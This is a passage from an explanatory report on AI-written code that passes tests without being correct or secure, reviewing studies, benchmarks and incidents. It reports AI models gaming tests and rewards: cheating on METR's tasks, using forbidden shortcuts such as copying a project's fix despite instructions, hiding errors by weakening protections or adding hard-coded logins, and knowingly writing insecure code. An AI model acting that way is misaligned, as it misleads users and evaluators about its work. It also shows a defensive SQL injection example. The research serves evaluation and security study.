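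A further experiment supports the explanation that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the same kind of model for actual correctness, it wrote correct programs more often, and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

#### How far the result carries

The model had 7 billion adjustable parameters, far fewer than current assistants have, and the puzzles don't resemble a tip calculator or a school-trip app. The simulated reward used only two tests, and training on larger test suites or better human reviews leaves less room for the same effect. There were also only ten reviewers. Nine did worse on the trained model's programs, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues didn't vary the reviewers' skill or the time limit, so we can't tell from the study how either would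 have affected the results.

Trying a few obvious inputs may be an unreliable way to compare a newer assistant with an older one. If the newer assistant's programs hold up better, they may be correct more often, or their mistakes may have moved to inputs that people rarely try.

### Eleven hours or 270

Current models are far more capable, and their gaming of tests has become a practical problem for evaluators. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR detected cheating, such as breaking a task's rules or using a loophole,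 more often than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts that METR classed as cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

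The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and it lies well outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. R&D World reports that discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its reasoning, and required METR to get its approval before publishing.

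Someone who sees only that the tests passed has to count every pass, as the last row does. METR could tell the rows apart because it examined how the model had worked, which a user with only a finished program and passing tests usually can't do. METR's tasks are longer and harder than most personal requests, so the rate of cheating on them doesn't show how often an assistant games the tests of a small app.

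### Stronger tests for training

If weak tests teach a model to write code that passes without being correct, stronger tests should teach it to write better code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, tested this idea in October on tasks much like those of SWE-bench. They took 17,861 public training tasks whose tests already met the usual standard of failing on the old code and passing on the human fix. For 5,351 of them (30%), an AI agent working only from the problem report could write a plausible but wrong patch that still earned the full reward. In another 1,233 tasks, the tests required something that the report never mentioned, so the researchers rewrote those reports.

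They managed to strengthen the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 weak tasks. Every new check had to accept the human fix and follow from the report or the software's established behaviour, so that it didn't merely copy the details of one solution. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

By step 250, the model trained with stronger tests had mastered 29.0% of the training tasks, meaning that all eight of its attempts at a task passed, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the original tests. But on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems weren't part of the training, the model trained with stronger tests led at every point of comparison. It scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other model's best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. Part of the apparent mastery under the original tests therefore came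 from the tests accepting incorrect programs.

Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run for each version, and the models are small. SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests, though it used the same ones for both models. The result is still the clearest evidence so far that the strength of the tests affects what a model learns as well as its score.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also checked for gaming during evaluation. In 19 of 60 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a larger model found a way to get the answer without solving the problem, which raised its success rate from 50% to 65%. After the researchers blocked those routes, they found no such runs.

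Other researchers try to keep the tests from becoming too easy as the model improves. *Code-A1* (2026) trains two models against each other, one that writes programs and one that writes tests, and rewards the test writer when its new tests are harder for the programs than earlier ones. It also keeps the tests that earlier programs failed, so that the program writer doesn't lose the ability to pass them. Rewarding difficulty alone would favour tests that no program could pass, so the test writer is also rewarded for valid tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) sets the same two conditions, that a suite should accept the reference solution and expose plausible wrong ones. Checking the first condition requires a program already known to be correct, which benchmark problems include but a new request to an assistant does not.

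## Why code that works can still be insecure

Most tests check functional correctness, meaning that a program returns the intended results for its intended uses. A program can pass these tests and still have vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make it do what its owner did not intend. These flaws may never cause a wrong answer for an honest user.

A functional test checks whether an intended use works, and one successful run shows that it does for one input. Security depends on whether any input an attacker might choose does harm, including inputs that no honest user would ever enter. The rule of three doesn't help here because it assumes that test inputs resemble real use. If 10,000 people sign up on a website without a problem, the failure rate for people like them is probably below 0.03%, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that does harm.

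### Text that becomes a command

Suppose the organiser of a charity dinner asks an assistant for a page where guests can sign up. The program stores each name in a database, an organised collection of records, and marks the guest as unpaid until the money arrives. Programs send instructions to most databases in a language called SQL, and programmers call such an instruction a query. The assistant uses SQLite, a small database common in personal apps, and writes:

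```
query = "INSERT INTO guests (name, paid) VALUES ('" + name + "', 'no')"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line builds the query by joining pieces of text around the guest's name, and the second sends it to the database. When Maria Lopez signs up, the database receives this:

```
INSERT INTO guests (name, paid) VALUES ('Maria Lopez', 'no')
```

It adds a row for Maria Lopez and marks her as unpaid. The organiser tries a few more names, and they all appear correctly on the guest list. A suite of fifty such names would pass too, with 100% coverage. Then somebody types this into the name box:

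```
Eve', 'yes') --
```

The program joins the text as before, so the database receives this:

```
INSERT INTO guests (name, paid) VALUES ('Eve', 'yes') --', 'no')
```

In SQL, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so the database takes "Eve" as the name and "yes" as the payment. The two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database ignores. Eve now appears on the list as a guest who has paid. This attack is called SQL injection.

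The safe version is just as short:

```
db.execute("INSERT INTO guests (name, paid) VALUES (?, 'no')", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The program passes the name separately from the command, so the database never interprets the name as SQL. Eve's entire entry would appear on the list as the name of an unpaid guest. For a name like Maria Lopez, both versions store the same row and show the same page, so the organiser could tell them apart only by reading the code or entering hostile input.

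An ordinary name like O'Brien does expose the unsafe version, because the apostrophe ends the text too early, which makes the query invalid, and the sign-up fails. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of machine-made inputs, might find the same error. If the organiser reports it, the assistant may switch to the safe version. But it could instead replace the error with the message "Please enter a valid name", which would hide the evidence of the flaw and leave Eve's trick working.

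Injection can also expose other people's data. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of security tests, describes a case in NocoBase, a platform for building software without code. NocoBase pasted record identifiers into a database query, so an attacker could craft an identifier that added a second request and also retrieved, for example, the scrambled passwords in another table.

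### What the owner of an account never tries

Access control is the set of rules about who may see or change what. Suppose the dinner guests can log in and view their bookings, and Maria's is at a web address ending in /booking/1041. The program checks that she has logged in, then displays the booking without checking that it is hers. If she changes the number in the address to 1040, she sees another guest's name, phone number and dietary needs.

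Users normally don't encounter this flaw, because every link on the site leads to their own booking. A test suite with one account doesn't catch it either. To catch it, the suite needs a second account and a test that passes only if the program refuses one account's request for the other's booking. Hiding the "Delete" button from ordinary guests doesn't help if the server carries out any delete request it receives, because a guest can send the request without the button.

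Log-in pages can fail in the same way. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found a published app that looks up the visitor's email address and never checks the password. The code has a reminder to add the check later, followed by "For now, just log them in". Users who enter their correct password get in, so they would discover the problem only by typing a wrong one, which few people do on purpose.

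### Scoring the same program for function and security

Researchers measure how often working code is insecure by running functional tests and security tests on the same programs. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) did this for backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer requests from strangers. They specified 28 small applications and asked 11 models to write each one with 14 programming toolkits, or 392 tasks per model.

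Functional tests checked that each program handled requests as specified. Attacks by security experts then tested whether it could be broken. Some used only requests any visitor could send, such as text the server might run as a command. Others searched the program's database afterwards for badly protected passwords. Vero and colleagues preferred attacks to static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, partly because static analysis raises false alarms and misses real flaws.

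OpenAI's o1 had the highest functional score, 60%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of programs that both worked and survived every attack, 35%. For each model, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that survives may have vulnerabilities the experts didn't test for, so the true share of secure programs may be lower than measured.

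*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities that programmers had fixed in Python projects. Each task starts from the version of a project just before the fix. One AI agent deleted the vulnerable feature from that version, and another wrote a request for it without mentioning security. The assistant being tested has to write the feature again. The project's own tests, 67 per task on average, check whether the new code works, and the tests that came with the fix, 3.5 per task on average, check whether it is secure.

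A task qualified only if the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. So in all 186 tasks, an insecure program written by a human had already passed the functional tests.

The best combination in the study, Claude 4 Sonnet running in a tool called SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57% of the 186 tasks, or about 106. Only about 22 of those solutions were also secure. The abstract's figure of "only 11.8% are secure" is a share of all 186 tasks, not of the working solutions. When Zhao and colleagues told the assistant which kind of weakness to avoid, the code became more secure, but the functional score fell by about 7 points.

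Newer models have improved much more at writing code that works than at writing secure code. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on SusVibes, a benchmark some of them also worked on, and on 82 similar tasks in JavaScript and TypeScript, two languages common on the web. Most of the 82 come from vulnerabilities that programmers fixed in 2026.

| Benchmark and model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working programs that are insecure |
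|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, best scores of 11 models | 60% | 35% | about half |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes, Muse Spark 1.3 | 79.6% | 15.6% | 80% |
| SusVibes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 21.5% | 75% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, Muse Spark 1.3 | 82.9% | 19.5% | 76% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.7% | 18.3% | 80% |

On SusVibes, GPT-5.6 Sol's functional score was 27 points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, but its combined score was 10 points higher. The comparison is rough because the two models ran in different agent software. Wang and colleagues report the same kind of gap between function and security on SecureVibeBench, a 2026 benchmark of 105 tasks from C and C++ projects.

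Some SusVibes scores may also be too high because the assistant used the project's own version of the feature. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs on the benchmark in which the assistant could access the project's history and the internet. In 16% of them, it found and used the project's version, usually by looking through old changes, although the instructions forbade this. When they tested the models in the table, they blocked commands that download code.

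These rates don't apply to everyday requests, because SusVibes contains only features that a human programmer once wrote insecurely, and Vero and colleagues picked applications with something to attack. A tip calculator that runs on one phone and stores nothing gives an attacker very little to exploit.

### When a security test is wrong

A security test can reject secure code or pass insecure code. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the Wang, Pradel and Liu who compared SWE-bench patches with the human fixes, measured how often this happens. They treat a rejection as a positive finding of a vulnerability, so their "false positive" is a false rejection and their "false negative" is a false acceptance.

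One study compared two test suites for each of 347 tasks. The project's programmers wrote one suite along with their fix for the vulnerability, and the study's own tool, AuraForge, produced the other. In AuraForge, one AI agent reads the public record of a vulnerability and describes the harm an attacker could do and the ways to attempt it. Another agent writes tests that carry out those attacks and check that the harm doesn't happen. At least one of the tests must fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code.

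Both suites judged the same 2,450 solutions by two AI models, all of which had already passed the functional tests.

| | Programmers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, out of 635 secure solutions | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |
| Accepted, out of 1,815 vulnerable solutions | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |

Of the 106 false rejections by the programmers' tests, 68 came from tests that required some detail of the original fix. For example, markdownify, a tool that converts web pages into lightly formatted text, marked each heading with as many # signs as its level. Real headings have levels 1 to 6, but a page could contain a heading tag with the level 9,999,999, which would make the tool write about ten million signs. A larger number could exhaust the computer's memory. The programmers fixed this by treating any level above 6 as 6, and their test checks for this at level 10. Four AI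 solutions failed the test because they left such headings as plain text, which stops the attack just as well.

Most of the 30 false acceptances came from tests that tried only one attack. Sentry, an error-monitoring service, lets employees log in through their company's system. If that system reports an email address that already has a Sentry account, Sentry asks the visitor to confirm that the login and the account belong together. The vulnerable version didn't check who was confirming, so an attacker who got the company's system to report a victim's address could take over the victim's account. The programmers' test tried this only with a visitor who hadn't logged in. Four AI solutions passed by checking that the visitor was logged in, without checking that the visitor owned the account. An attacker logged in to any other account could still take over the victim's.

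The low rate of false acceptances is partly due to the method. When both suites gave the same verdict, as they did for 93% of the solutions, Wang and colleagues assumed it was correct, so a solution with a flaw that both missed counted as secure. For each of the other 179 solutions, an AI judge wrote and tried its own attack. The researchers checked a sample of 33 rulings by hand and overturned 2. Wang and colleagues were also evaluating their own tool, and the tests check only for the vulnerability behind each task, so a "secure" solution may have others.

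Test errors don't explain why so many working solutions on SusVibes are insecure. For Python, the programmers' tests rejected 12.8% of the secure solutions and accepted 3.8% of the vulnerable ones. If the SusVibes tests made errors at the same rates, the true secure share of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions would be about 26%, compared with the measured 25.5%. The errors nearly cancel because vulnerable solutions far outnumber secure ones.

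### Vulnerabilities in 200 published apps

Benchmark tasks are artificial, so Deng and colleagues looked at apps that people had put online. They searched GitHub for traces of two assistants, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They discarded very small, very large and barely documented projects, and kept only those in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of all changes and lines. That left 9,041 projects, almost all web applications. Of these, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers chose 200 of them at random.

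Four AI audits of each app produced 11,150 reports, which Deng and colleagues reduced to 2,125 possible vulnerabilities by merging duplicates. Another agent traced whether an attacker's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining 1,287 and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

Two outside researchers audited 20 projects, without seeing its results, to check what this process had missed. They found nothing new, which suggests a miss rate below about 15% by the rule of three.

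Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those apps was six. The reviewers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity. Broken access control affected 64% of the apps, injection 54%, and authentication failures 51.5%.

More than half of the vulnerabilities (658) broke a security rule that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as checking input before using it. Deng and colleagues note that failing to follow such rules often has no visible effect, so it may go unnoticed.

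Another 100 vulnerabilities appeared when the assistant removed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one app, login had stopped working, and the assistant added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. This removed the error, so the app looked better to anyone judging it by running it. Thirteen more vulnerabilities came from technical details the assistant made up. One app called an encryption function that doesn't exist, but the surrounding code caught the error and continued, storing secrets without effective encryption.

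#### Asking again for the same features

Deng and colleagues also recreated the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities had arisen, and asked assistants for the same features again. With a short, non-expert request, GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, reintroduced the vulnerability in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%, and adding ready-made security instructions reduced it to 11.9%. Asking the assistant to review its own changes barely helped (23.8%), and using the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did not help (26.2%). Detailed technical requests raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the assistant followed them more literally.

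In about a fifth of the runs that reintroduced a vulnerability, the assistant explicitly recognised the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. A user who looks only at the running app would miss a warning left in the code.

#### What the 91% covers

The sample leaves out private projects and people who rewrote more than a tenth of the code by hand, some of whom may have fixed vulnerabilities. It also leaves out projects with fewer than 500 lines of code, and larger apps had more vulnerabilities on average. The 91% may therefore be too high for small personal tools or for code that a programmer has revised. It also counts an app with one minor flaw the same as an app that lets anyone log in as anyone else. The study didn't include comparable human-written apps, so it doesn't show that assistants write less secure apps than people do.

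### Apps left open to anyone

Some apps expose data without any mistake in the code, because the owner published them without a log-in. The owner sees the same page whether or not strangers can open it. In 2026, the Israeli security firm RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026).

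Other outlets describe the 5,000 differently. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* calls them apps built for corporate purposes and says 40% of them (2,000) contained sensitive data without basic security controls. Futurism, summarising a Wired story, reports that the 5,000 had almost no security or authentication and that 40% exposed sensitive data. The share of items that exposed sensitive data is therefore about 1.3% or about 0.5%, and two of the three accounts support the lower figure.

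Axios checked several of the apps itself and confirmed that they exposed private data, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and complete customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting.

The companies behind the tools objected. Lovable and Wix, which owns Base44, said RedAccess hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Wix added that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Replit's chief executive said people expect a public app to be open to the public.

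RedAccess counted only things that were already public, so its figures don't show what share of all apps made with these tools is exposed by accident. They also can't be compared with the 91%, because Deng and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities in the code whether or not an app held anything sensitive. *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that researchers have since found over 35,000 apps made with the assistant Grok that anyone could open, some of which exposed patient records and employees' passwords or other credentials.

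#### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, went viral in January 2026. Its founder said he hadn't written a single line of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how Wiz researchers got into Moltbook's database within minutes.

The researchers began by browsing Moltbook like ordinary visitors and reading the code that every visitor's browser downloads. It contained a key to the site's database, which was hosted on a service called Supabase. Supabase designed this kind of key to be public, and rules in the database are supposed to control which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook didn't have those rules, so anyone with the key could read and alter everything. The researchers found 1.5 million tokens, each of which would let its holder take over an agent's account, as well as 35,000 email addresses and thousands of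 private conversations. A security researcher named Jameson O'Reilly found the same problem independently.

Moltbook drew attention because it was famous, so the case can't show how often such rules are missing. But it shows that a site can work for its users while its database is open to anyone, and that a repair can easily fall short. Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer on the evening of 31 January. The first fix protected three tables, and the second protected four more. The researchers then found that they could still edit other people's posts, and changed one to prove it. After a third fix, they found more open tables, one of which held more than 29,000 email addresses. The fourth fix protected those, a little over three hours after the first message.

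## How users and non-programmers judge AI-written code

Several experiments have tested programmers' judgment of how far to trust working code from an AI assistant, mostly on tasks where careless code works but is insecure. The programmers' confidence was often misplaced. There is less evidence about people who cannot program, and it comes from surveys, studies of code explanations and single cases.

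### Forty-seven people and five small tasks

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI assistant. After exclusions, 33 people had the assistant and 14 didn't. Most were university students, and 15% were professionals. The assistant ran on Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. Everyone could search the web and run their code, and had up to two hours.

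Participants got six small tasks, each with a common security mistake to avoid. The researchers left one task out of the analysis because its wording was too vague. Two researchers graded every answer for correctness and security.

| Task | Working, with assistant | Working, without | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 67% | 79% | 21% | 43% |
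| Sign a message | 55% | 64% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 45% | 36% | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 52% | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in C | 15% | 21% | 21% | 14% |

An answer could count as secure without working, so the assistant group has more secure answers than working ones in the last row.

A digital signature lets anyone check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The method in the signing task needs a fresh secret number for each signature, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the sender's key. The assistant often suggested a library (a package of ready-made code) that chose the number unsafely, even when the library's documentation contained a warning that it was insecure. Only one of the 33 people with the assistant gave a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 without.

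In the file task, the function had to refuse any file outside the folder /safedir. The assistant's code often checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir". The path /safedir/../private.txt passes that check but leads outside the folder, because ".." means "go up one level". Someone who tested the code with one file inside the folder and one in a different folder would get the right result both times.

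The database task carried the same injection risk as the charity dinner's sign-up page, and the assistant often wrote vulnerable code. According to the paper's text, 36% of the people with the assistant left their program open to injection, compared with 7% of those without. The paper's results table instead gives 21% for the second group, which is three people rather than one, and the table's figures add up to the whole group only with three. The paper reports p = 0.041, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, but that figure matches the 7%. With 21%, p is about 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

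### Tests that passed on insecure code

A person's own tests can mislead them. One participant asked the assistant for the signing function and got code that stopped with an error. The participant worked out from the error message that a library was missing, added it, wrote some tests, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer. A signature made with a predictable number passes verification like any other, so testing whether signing works can't reveal the flaw.

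The other participant was working on the C task, which was to turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". The assistant first replied in JavaScript. The participant added "function in c" to the request and got a program that worked but left out the commas. After the participant also added "with commas", the output was right.

The participant's tests missed three more faults. The program reserved too little memory because it left no room for the invisible marker that C puts at the end of every piece of text. Writing past the end of reserved memory often has no visible effect, but it can crash a program or let an attacker break in. The program could also mishandle numbers too large for the space it gave them, and it never checked whether the library functions it called had succeeded.

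### Confidence and trust

Participants rated how secure they thought their answers were. On all five tasks, those with the AI assistant gave higher ratings on average than those without it, although their answers were less secure on four of the tasks. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated their confidence that it was secure at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it.

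People with the assistant also rated how much they trusted it to write secure code. Those with insecure answers trusted it more. In the file task, their average rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among the roughly four people with secure answers. In the signing task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0, but the 1.0 is one person's rating.

Participants gave these ratings after the work, so the ratings don't show that distrust made people careful. Some may have trusted the assistant less because they already knew about the security risk and saw the assistant make the mistake. Other measurements fit that explanation. In the database task, people with no security experience copied 25% of the assistant's suggestions, while people with some experience copied 7%. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. One participant who was weak in JavaScript said,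 "I trusted the machine to know more than I did", and someone who can't program is in that position with every language.

### How much weight the result can bear

The paper's abstract says that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", but the main analysis is less definite. After pooling the five tasks and adjusting for security training, student status and years of programming, the estimate is that having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, about the same effect as never having taken a security class. The p-value is 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

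No single task showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The encryption task came closest, with p = 0.018 against a threshold of 0.01. In the C task, the estimate favoured the assistant.

The group without the assistant was also so small that each person in it counts for seven percentage points. For the signing task, Perry and colleagues report p = 0.039, but only four people in the whole study succeeded at it, and the test they used is unreliable with so few successes. An exact test on the same counts gives p of about 0.07.

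The effect could still be real, since four of the five tasks point the same way, but the study can't establish its size. The assistant was also much weaker than current ones. Participants struggled to get it to write C at all, and none used its output directly in the C task.

### Experiments that found little or no effect on security

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment, *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 students wrote a C program for handling a linked list, which is a chain of records. An assistant built on Codex made the students' code correct more often and raised the number of critical security bugs by at most 10%. Perry and colleagues call the experiment's security result inconclusive. They note that their own C task was the only one of their tasks that gave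 no evidence against the assistant, so some of the disagreement may come from the language.

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, tested GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Their 25 participants, mostly graduate students, each solved one problem in C with Copilot and another without it. One problem was to write a sign-in function, and the other was to carry out a list of transactions from a file. The researchers told everyone to write secure code. Two reviewers then checked each program for up to about a dozen kinds of vulnerability and scored it from 0 (all found) to 100 (none found).

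Seventeen people produced programs for both problems that compiled and passed a basic test. Their average security score was 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without it. Eight people scored higher with Copilot, and nine scored higher without it. Asare and colleagues report that Copilot helped on the harder problem and had no effect on the easier one. With or without Copilot, programs that passed the basic test contained about a third of the vulnerabilities the reviewers were looking for.

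### No secure programs from 44 professionals

A more recent study by Mousavi and colleagues used only professional developers. Each of the 44 wrote two Java programs, one without an assistant and one with Copilot, which by then ran on GPT-4o. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to write a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a person's Gmail account, with that person's permission. The researchers told the developers that they would assess the programs for security as well as function.

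Copilot helped people produce working code. All 44 connection programs worked, but developers with Copilot took 14 minutes on average and the others took 26. In the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, and their average time was 23 minutes instead of 62.

Two reviewers then examined every program that worked or needed only small changes to work. None was fully secure, whether or not it was written with Copilot. For example, all 44 connection programs failed to check that the certificate a server uses to prove its identity belonged to the server they meant to reach. A program without this check still connects to the real server, so the omission has no effect until somebody intercepts the connection and presents a certificate for a different server.

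A single mistake was enough to fail a program, and everybody failed. The study can therefore show whether Copilot moves people closer to a secure program only by counting separate mistakes, and those counts differed very little. For example, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it allowed outdated forms of encryption.

After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The counts below come from the published percentages.

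| Task | Agreed, with Copilot | Agreed, without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Gmail counter | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |

After 62 of the 88 tasks, the developers agreed that they had solved the task securely, although no program passed the security review. They disagreed after only 11 and were neutral after the rest. In the Gmail task without Copilot, 14 people believed their solution was secure, though only 10 had a working program. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these ratings because, as the table shows, the difference went in opposite directions in the two tasks.

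The experiments disagree about whether an assistant makes people more confident than they should be. Perry and colleagues found that it did, while Mousavi and colleagues found that most professionals were overconfident with or without one. The two studies used different models and different kinds of participant, so each result may hold for its own group. Both results imply that a developer's belief that a program is secure is weak evidence that it is.

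#### Asking the assistant about security

Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One had a working Gmail program and asked for a security review. Copilot recommended, among other things, encrypting the stored login credentials. The developer read the advice but did not act on it before finishing the task.

The other developer told Copilot to behave as a security expert. Its first program accepted any certificate from any server, which defeats the purpose of certificates. Copilot corrected the fault only when the developer asked it to double-check the code for security.

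The researchers then added a similar request to the end of the 38 conversations they still had. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 programs that allowed outdated encryption, but only 42% of those that didn't check whose certificate they had received. In the Gmail task, it gave sensible advice about storing secrets but never mentioned several other flaws that all the programs shared. A user who makes such a request may therefore get a better program but wrongly believe that the review was complete.

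### Business users and a flawed sales analysis

People who can't program have even less to judge code by, though they often know more than the assistant about the job the program is for. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether that knowledge is enough. They recruited 10 people with degrees who worked in marketing, sales or business development and regularly used marketing data, but had no professional experience in programming or data science.

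Llama 3.1, an AI model, wrote and ran code for eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales, then explained in plain English what the code did and what the results were. Participants saw the explanation but not the code, and had to list any shortcomings. Virk and Liu tried unusually hard to make them suspicious. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, participants first had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

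Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones. In one task, the AI had to find how much the company could raise its sales by changing things such as advertising, but it considered only amounts the company had spent before. Nobody noticed that this ruled out spending more than ever on advertising, an obvious option for anyone in marketing. Most participants also missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays.

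Some flaws were easier to notice. In another task, the AI had to find the effect of choosing the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars but tried only 1,000 dollars, and five of the ten participants noticed. Participants were generally better at spotting errors in the explanation than omissions.

The participants sometimes objected to things that were right. One thought the AI should have used more of the data to test its prediction than to build it, the reverse of normal practice. Others overlooked real problems. The AI reported the accuracy of one model as a "mean squared error" of about 134 million, from which a business reader can't tell whether the predictions are any good. A marketing associate found no "obvious deficiencies" in the method, while a chief marketing officer complained that readers were "just supposed to trust the results".

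#### Clearer steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu thought people might miss the AI's decisions because the decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs of text, or because nothing suggested the AI could have decided differently. They gave 18 new participants explanations in numbered steps, and for half of the tasks they added two alternatives to each step.

The steps made the simplest flaw much easier to see, and eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tried only one price. With the alternatives added, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra technical text distracted them. In four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. With nine people per version, these differences might not hold up in a larger study. Some people were much better than others at using the alternatives, and neither professional experience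 nor time spent explained why.

#### What the study leaves out

The participants judged a method from a description, without running any code. A real user could have entered a price of 1,100 dollars and seen whether the prediction changed. But Virk and Liu had corrected any explanations that misdescribed the code, and a real user has no guarantee that an explanation is accurate.

Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the study can't show how often participants would have rejected a sound one. Someone who objected to everything would have scored well. The most important result is therefore how many serious flaws participants missed while being paid to look for them.

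### Similar doubts, different checking

A survey by Fawzy and colleagues suggests that failing to expect faults is not the main reason non-programmers miss them. Its 162 respondents, recruited through an online research platform, all practised vibe coding and were split equally among non-developers, novices and professional developers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

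The three groups gave very similar answers about the quality of AI-written code. The median respondent in each group agreed that such code "sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when run" and that they usually run the code once to see if it works.

The groups differed when something went wrong. The table shows the median answers.

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
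|---|---|---|---|
| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never check it. Yet the median respondent in every group agreed that they test or review the code carefully. People who can't read the code presumably test it by running it more than once.

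Fawzy and colleagues describe a "perception-action gap", in which people know that AI-written code may be wrong but differ in their ability to do something about it. They present the gap as a hypothesis because the survey asked people what they do and didn't observe them. The survey also asked only about general quality, so people who agree that AI-written code is fragile may still not know that it can expose their data.

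#### Practice or professional status

The differences between professionals and other users were no longer measurable once the researchers accounted for how long people had used vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without it. People who coded more on their own checked AI-written code more often and were less likely to respond to an error by prompting again.

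Programming experience may still matter, because much of the difference between the groups is in how much they code without an assistant. Among the non-developers, 46% never did, while about half of the professionals did so for 11 or more hours a week. The survey also suggests that someone without a programming job could learn the habit of checking through practice. But it surveyed people only once, and careful people may simply be more inclined to learn to code.

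The boundaries between the groups were somewhat unclear. Of 96 people who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time, but only one switched between non-developer and professional.

#### Accounts from blogs and forums

*Vibe Coding in Practice*, an earlier review by the same three researchers, collected 518 first-hand descriptions from 101 blogs, articles and forum posts. Many of the people in these accounts skipped testing, used the output unchanged or asked the assistant to check its own work. Some had built a product they couldn't repair when it failed.

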